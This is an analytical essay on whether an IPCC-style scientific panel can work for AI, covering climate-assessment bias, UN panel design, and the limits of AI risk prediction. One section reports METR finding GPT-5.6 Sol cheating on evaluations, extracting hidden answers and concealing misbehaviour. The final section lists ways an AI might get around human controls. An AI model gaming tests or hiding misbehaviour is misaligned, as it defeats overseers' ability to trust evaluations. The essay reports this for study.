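All three IPCC projections passed both tests. The first IPCC report projected that forcing would grow 55 per cent faster than it did, but its estimate of warming per unit of forcing was about right. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias in either direction, which is good evidence against the idea that the underlying science is exaggerated throughout, at least for temperature. They did not test projections of sea level or harm to people.

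The IPCC has also corrected models that ran too hot. In some models available for its Sixth Assessment Report, doubling carbon dioxide led to more than 5 degrees of warming. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the IPCC responded by making its own projections, which were closer to those of the previous generation of models.

### How severity shifts from report to summary to press

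A summary can be slanted even when the projections behind it are sound. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used large language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. It compared the Summary for Policymakers with the Technical Summary, a more detailed digest of the same volume, and then press coverage with the Summary for Policymakers. At both steps the claims moved towards the severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts.

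If a technical text gives a sea-level rise of 0.28 to 1.01 metres, a summary that mentions only "up to one metre" says nothing false but draws attention to the worst case. Most of the shift that Galiani and colleagues found came from this kind of selective emphasis, and less came from dropping the IPCC's terms for uncertainty.

Roger Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, reports that the average shift between the two IPCC summaries ranged from 4 to 13 per cent of the maximum possible upward shift. The language models scored each pair on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, and the largest average shift, in 2007, was only about a quarter of a point. The press added another 5 to 9 per cent. The direction was the same for all three language models, which came from different companies.

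This supports a mild form of CEI's charge that the IPCC stresses risk. Some of the emphasis may be proper, because the IPCC asks its authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences. The paper is preliminary, and its data files were not yet public when Pielke wrote. The scoring also depends on language models' judgment of climate claims, which is imperfect enough that researchers built a benchmark, *ClimateX* (2023), to compare models' confidence ratings with those of IPCC authors. Finally, comparing two published texts cannot separate the scientists' influence from the governments'. That would require comparing the authors' final draft with the version that governments approved.

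Pielke believes these results refute Brysse and colleagues, but both papers could be right about the same report. Brysse and colleagues compared projections with later events, while Galiani and colleagues compared one text with another. The 2007 assessment had the largest shift towards severity, yet its sea-level range left out any acceleration of ice flow. Even a summary that quoted only the top of that range, 0.59 metres, would have been far below the two metres that some scientists soon thought possible.

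### Pielke's case for a better IPCC

Pielke, who studies science policy, supports formal assessments and told the US Congress that if the IPCC did not exist, it "would have to be invented". He thinks the slant begins before anyone drafts a summary, with the choice of emissions scenarios. Many researchers used RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, and some presented it as "business as usual", but Pielke considers it implausible. Galiani and colleagues attributed almost none of the shift to a preference for worst-case scenarios. Pielke replies that such scenarios often supply the top of the range, so stressing the top also stresses them. He does not allege misconduct, since the scientists at each stage had ordinary professional reasons for their choices.

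*IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), an article in Pielke's newsletter The Honest Broker, examines how IPCC authors select research. The literature has grown so fast that the share they cite fell from over 60 per cent in the first assessment to about 20 per cent in the fifth. The sixth assessment's passage on hurricane damage in the United States cites one study that found an increase and omits eight with contrary results. In the section on tropical cyclones, 70 of 379 references were to work by five of the chapter's authors.

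Pielke picked these examples himself, and he wrote or co-wrote some of the omitted studies. The examples show that selective citation happens, but not how common it is. His verdict also varies by working group. He finds Working Group I mostly reliable in his areas of expertise, but he calls Working Group II "deeply politicized" and thinks a small community of modellers has captured much of Working Group III.

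His own experience does not fit CEI's claim that governments pack the author teams. The US government nominated him for a special report, but he says a senior IPCC official then told him that his conclusions on extreme events would keep him from ever being an author. If his account is accurate, the exclusion came from inside the IPCC, against a government's wishes. Excluded experts can still comment on drafts, but the authors decide what to change in response. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the most recent such review, of Working Group I's text, for August to October.

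### Whether the IPCC changed policy

Melugin cited the IPCC as "a good example of failure" in global regulation. The IPCC does not regulate, so a fairer question is whether it influenced the governments that do.

The timing suggests that the IPCC helped bring about climate treaties. Its first assessment appeared in 1990, two years before governments agreed the UN climate convention, and its fifth was complete a year before the Paris Agreement of 2015. However, governments were already considering a convention when they set up the IPCC. *The Controlled Panel* describes an earlier conference at Villach, Austria, in 1985, where experts from 29 countries reviewed the evidence on greenhouse gases. The historian Spencer Weart calls the conference a turning point. The concern that led to the IPCC might therefore have led to a treaty without it.

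The IPCC's 2018 special report on warming of 1.5 degrees had a more specific and visible influence. Governments had requested the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement. It found that staying near that limit would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero around 2050, and many governments later adopted that date as a target.

Emissions nevertheless rose by more than half after the first assessment, though they might have risen further without the IPCC. Radiative forcing grew more slowly than the first report had assumed, but this is weak evidence that the IPCC succeeded. Hausfather and colleagues traced much of a similar overestimate from 1988 to methane and halocarbons, and governments restrict many halocarbons under the treaty on the ozone layer. The IPCC probably helped governments agree on the problem and on some targets, but had much less effect on whether governments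 met those targets.

### Which faults an AI panel would share

An AI panel can avoid bargaining over wording if, like both existing ones, it does not ask governments to approve its text. This would remove only the distortion that governments cause, and the research does not show what share of the total that is.

An AI panel would still face pressure to conform, because that pressure arises whenever scientists write a joint text, but it is harder to predict whether the panel would understate or overstate danger. Brysse and colleagues traced some of the caution in climate science to geologists' long-standing distrust of catastrophic explanations. AI researchers do not share that tradition, so an AI panel might overstate danger rather than understate it as climate scientists did.

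A few unbalanced appointments would affect the UN panel, which has 40 members, more than the IPCC, which has hundreds of authors. The same man chairs both the UN panel and the Safety Report, which makes each less useful as a check on the other.

Newspapers would probably exaggerate an AI panel's findings whatever its design, but a panel can guard against slanted summaries and selective citation. The IPCC has said it will consider formal systematic reviews, in which authors search for and select studies by rules set in advance. Pielke hopes AI tools could independently check a summary's wording, and compares this with using cameras to check baseball umpires' calls. A study of 3.5 million pitches found that umpires slightly favoured pitchers of their own race, except where cameras checked their calls.

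## The argument for keeping the model and changing its design

Many supporters of an AI panel accept that AI differs from climate and that the IPCC has faults. They still want governments to work from a common assessment, because governments with different beliefs about what AI can do will find it hard to act together. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, suggests that even agreement on what nobody yet knows would help decision-makers who fear doing too little or too much. Supporters disagree about how to organise the work, especially about whether governments should approve the text.

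### Aims that conflict

The most detailed plan for a redesigned panel came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024 for experts on AI and international relations. Pouget and 23 co-authors published the plan the following month. At that time the Safety Report existed only as an interim edition, and UN member states had not yet agreed to create a panel.

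They first described an ideal assessment. Scientists would produce it at least once a year, to a high standard, on every important question about AI, and governments around the world would accept it. They then argued that no single organisation could produce such an assessment, because speed, breadth, rigour and political acceptance conflict with one another.

A report limited to the most advanced AI would be quicker to write, but governments might take that choice as a decision to put the risks of advanced AI first. Many of them worry more about missing the economic benefits. Pouget and colleagues included China, France and many low-income countries in this group, and thought that a report without their support might lead to little joint action. A broader report would suit these countries better, but it would take longer and give governments more to dispute, and Britain or the United States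 might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

Rigour conflicts with speed because peer review is slow. AI researchers publish much of their important work without it, and companies keep the most recent data to themselves, so anyone writing an up-to-date report has to check many sources independently. Rigour can also conflict with getting policymakers' assent. Scientists who work independently are freer to follow the evidence, but policymakers are more likely to accept findings they helped to draft. Policymakers who take part may weaken the findings, especially estimates of how likely future events are.

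The UN panel has since partly tested this argument. At the launch of its preliminary report, Maria Ressa said that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. The report covered seven domains, so the panel was able to be both broad and fast, at least for a preliminary report. But it did not ask governments to approve the text, which is the step most likely to have slowed it down.

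### A slow report and a fast one

Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the aims between two bodies, which they called a two-track approach. On the slow track, a UN panel would cover a wide range of risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, and governments would help produce the reports, much as they do at the IPCC. They thought this would be worth the time, partly because the people involved would also take part in national policymaking and other international negotiations.

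They considered three bodies as models for the UN's work and preferred the IPCC, though they doubted that anyone could repeat its success. Later imitations had not gained the same standing, and the IPCC itself had become more politicised. The intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, works similarly but more flexibly. Its member states approve summaries in less detail, it forms working groups as it needs them, and its authors use indigenous and local knowledge. However, a 2019 review suggested that it needed to do more to inform policy.

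The UN committee on atomic radiation gives governments the least control. They supply data and comment on drafts but approve nothing. Pouget and colleagues thought this design would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries belong to it.

The fast track would continue the work of the Safety Report. Independent academics would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI and would have the final say over the text. Governments might only endorse the list of questions. The academics could then discuss forecasts and scenarios that governments would dispute if they drafted the text. Unlike the Safety Report, the new report would have a permanent host, long-term funding and contributors from more countries.

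The UN would formally request each fast report as an input to its own. The two bodies might also attend each other's meetings and share some advisers, experts and staff. But Pouget and colleagues warned against tying them too closely. Having to wait for the UN would slow the fast report down. If the UN relied on it alone for its account of advanced AI, countries that felt excluded might reject the UN's report too. They pointed out that outside work can influence the UN without any formal link, as happened with the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006.

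The OECD article, which supported the same division later in 2024, emphasised how long it takes to set up a slow body. Scientists and governments took almost ten years to establish the IPCC, which published its first report two years later. By comparison, some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. Even if they are wrong, governments relying on a slow track alone would have had no international assessment for most of a decade.

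### Finding a host for the fast report

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts on four criteria. A competent host would have resources, connections and experience. An independent one would resist capture by any one government or company, and a robust one would keep working despite disputes among its members or funders. An inclusive one would attract many countries, including at least those most involved in developing advanced AI.

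| | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| **OECD** | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| **International Science Council** | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study advanced models and their risks. The British and American institutes had attracted skilled staff and had close links to companies, but all the institutes were new, and it was unclear whether China would set one up or be welcome in the institutes' network. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had long produced expert annual reports, but its decisions require consensus among members, and China is not one of them. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent of the three and had members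 worldwide. But it relied on funding for individual projects and might have less influence with companies than a government body.

These ratings were meant only as a starting point. Still, none of the three hosts scored "strong" on both competence and inclusion, so narrowing the subject had not removed the conflict between expertise and wide participation.

They advised against having the UN host the fast report as well. The UN lacked a secretariat as knowledgeable as the British institute that supported the Safety Report, and running a political process alongside the fast report could compromise the scientists' independence. But if only one process were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report was probably the best choice.

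The institutes have since formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a July 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, proposes linking the institutes' work with the UN panel's so that more countries help decide what to measure and how. Linking them could give the panel some of the technical depth that Pouget and colleagues expected a UN body to lack.

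### The United Nations University's advice

Velasco and colleagues wrote their brief in December 2025, after the General Assembly created the UN panel. They approved of the decision to make its members independent experts, who could "diagnose" the state of the world without recommending policies. They also thought keeping assessment separate from regulation had consistently made earlier panels more credible.

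Velasco and colleagues wanted the panel to use more kinds of knowledge than earlier panels had. They thought social science research on how AI affects languages, cultures and societies should count as much as technical work. They also wanted to include what local communities know, as IPBES does, and what companies know, since most AI innovation happens in companies. The experience of IPBES suggests that this will slow the work, because IPBES authors have to reconcile different systems of knowledge.

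On speed, they supported annual reports and suggested adding short evaluations of particular questions, a method they credited to the Safety Report. Older bodies show that a panel can lose a direct route to the UN General Assembly by being quick. A joint group of UN agencies on marine pollution can rapidly convene 15 to 20 experts on a new threat such as plastic in the oceans, but its advice has to pass through several agencies. The radiation committee reports directly to the General Assembly.

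Velasco and colleagues say more about aims than methods. For example, they want the panel to learn from companies while avoiding conflicts of interest, but they do not explain how. Velasco is also close to the institution she assesses. She heads AI policy at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which, according to Tucker and colleagues, houses the panel's secretariat.

Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work, because the office has its own policy aims. Some governments seem to have shared this concern. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that member states did not want to give the office this job and looked to a working group of several UN bodies instead.

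The panel's funding raises a similar problem. Velasco and colleagues observe that the radiation committee gets stable funding from the UN's regular budget, while voluntary contributions can make a panel dependent on its donors. The AI panel's named donors are three governments and a private fund. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling such contributions so that no government pays for a particular piece of work.

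### Whether governments should approve the text

Hadrien Pouget, a co-lead author on the two-track plan, argued for government involvement in his essay *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*. On global issues, he wrote, "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". A government will find it harder to dismiss a sentence it has negotiated, and its officials will know what the report contains. In *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, De Pryck similarly argues that the IPCC should accept its political role or become obsolete.

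Bengio disagrees. At the launch in July 2026, a reporter compared the UN panel with the IPCC and asked whether a body that could only describe the science would achieve much. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that the truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep "a clean separation between the scientific part and the policy part".

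Earlier assessments give Pouget's claim little support. The radiation committee publishes its reports without government approval, and other agencies still base safety standards on them. No international body approved the Stern Review, yet Pouget and his co-authors cite its influence. Approval also does not guarantee results. Bremer and Wagner write that many people inside and outside the IPCC see a persistent disconnect between its scientific work and meaningful political action.

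An international assessment of agricultural science, which more than 400 experts carried out between 2005 and 2008, failed to win full agreement even though governments took part. The experts favoured ecological methods and criticised industrial farming. Governments negotiated the summaries in Johannesburg in April 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia withheld their full approval. Velasco and colleagues attribute the opposition to conflicting economic interests and entrenched policies.

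These cases suggest that a report's influence depends heavily on whether someone has the power and a reason to use it. Radiation agencies needed an account of the risks before they could set standards. An independent AI panel could be just as useful to a government that has decided to regulate and wants to know which risks to address.

Leaving governments out of an assessment does not prevent dilution, because experts can weaken a warning while negotiating among themselves. At the launch, Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (United Nations transcript). She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings take the most negotiation.

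A compromise between full approval and none is also possible. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed one in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the Oxford initiative's submission to the UN negotiations. Between 15 and 20 experts without current ties to government or industry would write an annual report. The experts would have to include every credible position, which might reduce the pull towards the centre. A council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms, would review the report.

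Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would require the votes of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. At the IPCC, by contrast, one determined government can hold up a sentence because the panel works by consensus.

Morse and colleagues would also require two-thirds of the council to approve the whole report, so 14 states acting together could block it. A large enough majority could overrule the experts on a scientific point, which would damage the report's credibility more than a footnote would.

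### How governments have treated the UN panel

The UN adopted neither of these plans. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Countries agreed more widely on protecting the panel from technology companies, though four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones.

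The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lets governments respond to the panel's work without approving its text. The co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. Bengio said at the launch that he and Ressa had met the Assembly on 19 June 2026, and that many states had asked about the concentration of power and countries' ability to control the AI they depend on.

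Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so its chairs have to work them out. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that outsiders could not tell whether governments can filter the panel's work or whether the panel sets its own agenda. The panel has said its members had full discretion over the preliminary report. Governments most clearly influence who sits on the panel and when it reports.

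The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution on 26 August 2025, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). In a separate decision on 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed as members the 40 people whom Guterres had recommended. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations record, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not take part, so despite the large margin, the states in favour made up only about three-fifths of the membership.

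The United States had asked for the vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that a vote had been necessary.

American opposition matters more than the country's one vote because, according to figures Ressa gave at the launch, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. China has 15 per cent. She said that avoiding recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" (United Nations transcript). But the American government had voted against the panel's membership less than five months earlier, so it may not want to use the report.

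A bigger role for governments would probably not have changed the American position. The United States objected to the UN dealing with the subject, and that objection would apply to an intergovernmental panel too. A UN record of a meeting at which states discussed the new panel shows that the United States also cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. If the panel had needed line-by-line approval, the United States could have blocked findings it disliked.

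Governments received the preliminary report on the day of its launch, and the panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. UN News (2026) described the meeting as two days of wrestling with how to regulate a technology that was changing faster than the rules. Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, writes that participants emphasised science-based collaboration, but its summary mentions no decision or commitment by governments.

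This does little to confirm Pouget's claim about irrelevance. The panel had published its report only five days before the meeting, and governments might have been just as slow to act on a text they had approved.

### Whether two bodies resolve the conflict

The two existing international reports do not follow the two-track model, because nobody is producing the slow, government-backed assessment that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The Safety Report is close to the fast track. The UN panel also reports every year, and its experts write without government approval.

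They had warned that a UN process led only by scientists would dilute the treatment of AI risks and give up the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The preliminary report does not support the first concern. Tucker and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and much less to the harms of existing systems. The concern about legitimacy has more support, since no government has had to say which findings it accepts.

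The panel's emphasis on frontier AI also brings its subject close to the Safety Report's. Tucker and colleagues think the panel's priorities mirror the research interests of some of its most prominent members, though they name nobody and do not question anyone's integrity. Some overlap between the two projects is to be expected because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

Having Bengio chair both the Safety Report and the UN panel has advantages. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to contribute to both reports and thought this would help align them. Bengio can tell the UN panel what the Safety Report's writers have learned. He has the final say over the Safety Report, but at the UN he co-chairs with Ressa and has to persuade 38 other members.

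The disadvantage is that a government that distrusts Bengio's judgment has a reason to discount both reports. Bengio also said at the launch that he and Ressa, like many scientists, take part in policy debates outside the UN. The panel therefore separates science from policy only in what it publishes, and governments may still judge it by what its chairs say elsewhere.

Even the original two-track model would have postponed part of the conflict. Scientists would publish the fast report, and governments would then argue about how much of it to accept in the slow one. That argument could be as long and as political as any at the IPCC, but the scientists' version would already be public, and anyone could compare it with the version governments agreed to.

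The UN could add a later stage of this kind without rewriting the panel's reports. The General Assembly already passes resolutions acknowledging the radiation committee's work, which Pouget and colleagues say reinforces the committee's legitimacy, and it could do the same for the AI panel. It could also use the footnotes that Morse and colleagues proposed, so that governments would have to identify the findings they dispute.

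## Whether AI has a theory that supports prediction

An AI panel needs firm findings, regardless of who approves its reports. Critics say AI research has no settled theory that could produce such findings. The fairest way to test this claim is to trace the climate and AI calculations from cause to consequence and compare how far each can be taken.

### From carbon dioxide to warming

Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the heat that the Earth radiates towards space. When people add more of it, the planet gains energy faster than it loses it. This extra heating, the forcing, grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds about the same amount:

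**Forcing ≈ 5.4 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)**

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material* (Smith, Nicholls and colleagues, 2021), part of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, starts from the 1750 carbon dioxide concentration of 278.3 parts per million. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so a doubling gives 3.75 watts per square metre. The paper adds 5 per cent because the atmosphere adjusts in ways that do not depend on surface warming, which brings the figure to 3.93. Hausfather and colleagues had used 3.7 in their test of older projections.

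The 5.4 is rounded, since the exact multiplier varies slightly with the concentration. It comes from a curve that researchers fitted to 48 detailed calculations of how greenhouse gases absorb radiation at each wavelength. For carbon dioxide, the curve differs from those calculations by at most 0.11 per cent.

The next step is from forcing to temperature. A warmer planet radiates more heat, so the Earth warms until it again loses as much energy as it gains. The feedback parameter, α, is the change in the planet's energy balance for each degree of warming, and it is negative in a stable climate:

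**Eventual warming = −forcing ÷ α**

In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimated α at −1.16 from the physical processes involved. Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives 3.4 degrees. But their very likely range for α, −1.81 to −0.51, gives 2.2 to 7.7 degrees. Clouds are the largest source of this uncertainty.

Physical theory alone therefore leaves a wide range. Forster and colleagues narrowed it with temperature records, evidence of ancient climates, and relationships between what models project and what scientists can observe. Their best estimate of the eventual warming was 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5, though they could not rule out more than 5. The full warming takes centuries. If carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year, it would double in 70 years, and their best estimate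 of the warming by then was 1.8 degrees.

Theory also let climate scientists check their work against the energy the Earth has gained, not only temperature. They calculated from the forcing and the feedbacks that the Earth should have gained about 340 zettajoules between 1971 and 2018 (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules). An independent estimate from observations, mostly of ocean heat, was 284 zettajoules, with a very likely range of 96 to 471.

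### From computing power to test scores

The equivalent calculation for AI would start with the computing power used to train a model. It would then estimate, in order, the model's prediction error, its test scores, its real abilities and the harm that might result.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. The model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results, an example of what researchers call a scaling law:

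**Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large N and D became.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If its developers had doubled the computing power and split the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, the loss would have fallen to 1.91. This means the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token would have risen from 14.4 to 14.8 per cent.

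This first step is about as precise as the first step in the climate calculation, but it has weaker foundations. The constants are fitted to training runs, and no accepted theory predicts their values. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, later refitted the DeepMind results and got noticeably different constants. The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now get much of their progress by training models further through trial and error, and by letting them work for longer before they answer.

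A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.91 does not show whether a model can write a working program or plan an experiment. No general formula converts loss into test scores, though researchers have had some success in predicting scores on particular tests. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth. On another test, however, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

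| Step | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause to first effect** | Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre | Doubling computing power cuts loss by a predictable amount |
| **First effect to main measure** | Very likely 2 to 5 degrees of eventual warming | Predictable for some tests |
| **Main measure to effects in the world** | Partly quantified, with wide ranges | No reliable conversion from scores to abilities |
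| **Effects to total harm** | Depends on scenarios and judgment | Depends on scenarios and judgment |

The AI calculation starts to fail at the second step and breaks at the third. Two recent studies show how.

### A measurement that depends on the scoring rule

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, gives a model tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which it would succeed half the time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

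METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code that would reveal information about the hidden tests.

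The model's time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer notes that under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If METR counted the cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

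Counting a cheating attempt as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

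METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. This may well be right, but METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend had continued, which is least reliable when capabilities jump suddenly, the case a safety assessment most needs to detect.

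Unlike the climate, models can also respond to being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that people had caught this. It wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low count of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it is good at hiding what it does, and scientists would need some understanding of its inner workings to tell which.

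### High scores and novices in the laboratory

Even an accurate test score may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. These results have led researchers and governments to fear that novices could use the models to make dangerous viruses.

The largest public trial of this possibility ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The participants received only safety and AI training, and worked alone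 on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Other results suggested that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. After seeing the results, they pooled the data and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as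 likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The range includes a small reduction in success, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely for the models they tested.

The participants' records suggest why high scores translated into so little practical help. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced incorrect sequences and named the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not always recognise the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

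Developers have since released much more capable models, so the trial is weak evidence that AI is safe today. It is better evidence that nobody could have predicted its result from test scores. The trial also tested only laboratory skill, and someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would need dangerous materials and a way to spread the virus as well.

### Estimating harm without a record of disasters

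Some researchers are trying to build the missing later steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than as risk itself. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target is defended. One method that the paper reviews breaks a scenario into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success:

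**Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success**

A risk model's estimate can depend heavily on untested assumptions. Suppose a hypothetical attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If AI help raises each chance to 70 per cent, the attack succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, more than five times as often. But if the same skill decides every step, so that an attacker who passes one passes them all, the same help raises the attack's chance of success only from 50 to 70 per cent. Most current risk models assume independence, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says is rarely justified. Modelling how quantities depend on each other takes far more data, since ten quantities have 45 possible pairings.

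The larger problem is checking the result. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with past floods, but the disasters that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Workshop participants suggested testing parts of a model with trials that measure how much AI helps novices. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example of what such trials could provide and how slow they are.

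Participants also expected to need several risk models built on different assumptions, just as climate scientists use several. Even if the models gave different estimates of the damage, governments could act on them if the same safeguard prevented most of the damage in each model. But each model covers only some of the ways that things could go wrong, so even a good set may underestimate the total damage.

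Nuclear engineers have long estimated the risk of accidents that have never happened by dividing a plant into parts such as pumps and valves, estimating how often each fails, and combining the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method does not carry over to AI because nobody can yet divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates, its behaviour changes when developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper recommends estimating probability and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and recording the reasons. This would suit an AI panel, because the IPCC's calibrated language already covers quantities known only to within a factor of ten.

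### Whether extinction is beyond scientific study

Even broad bands may be too ambitious for the most extreme risk. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They asked what a formal model would have to contain to help evaluate the argument for this hypothesis, but took no position on whether it is true.

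They compared this to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon. If the argument is that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle it, however accurate it is in other ways. For AI, they arrived at five conditions:

- The modeller must have tried to represent the real world reasonably accurately.
- Things that people care about, such as happiness or harm, must emerge from simpler parts of the model. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be useless, because much of the difficulty lies in defining those words.
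- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have at least one way around the limits that people set. It might act through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the controls because they are part of its surroundings, or use something that its designers did not know about.

Each condition makes a model more complicated. For rigorous proof, Kovarik and colleagues separately required that a team of outstanding experts could find the AI's best strategies and show that they are the best. This is possible for simple games, but not for the real world or any of the example environments they used to compare the five conditions. Experiments are also difficult, because a direct test might require building the dangerous AI. They concluded that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

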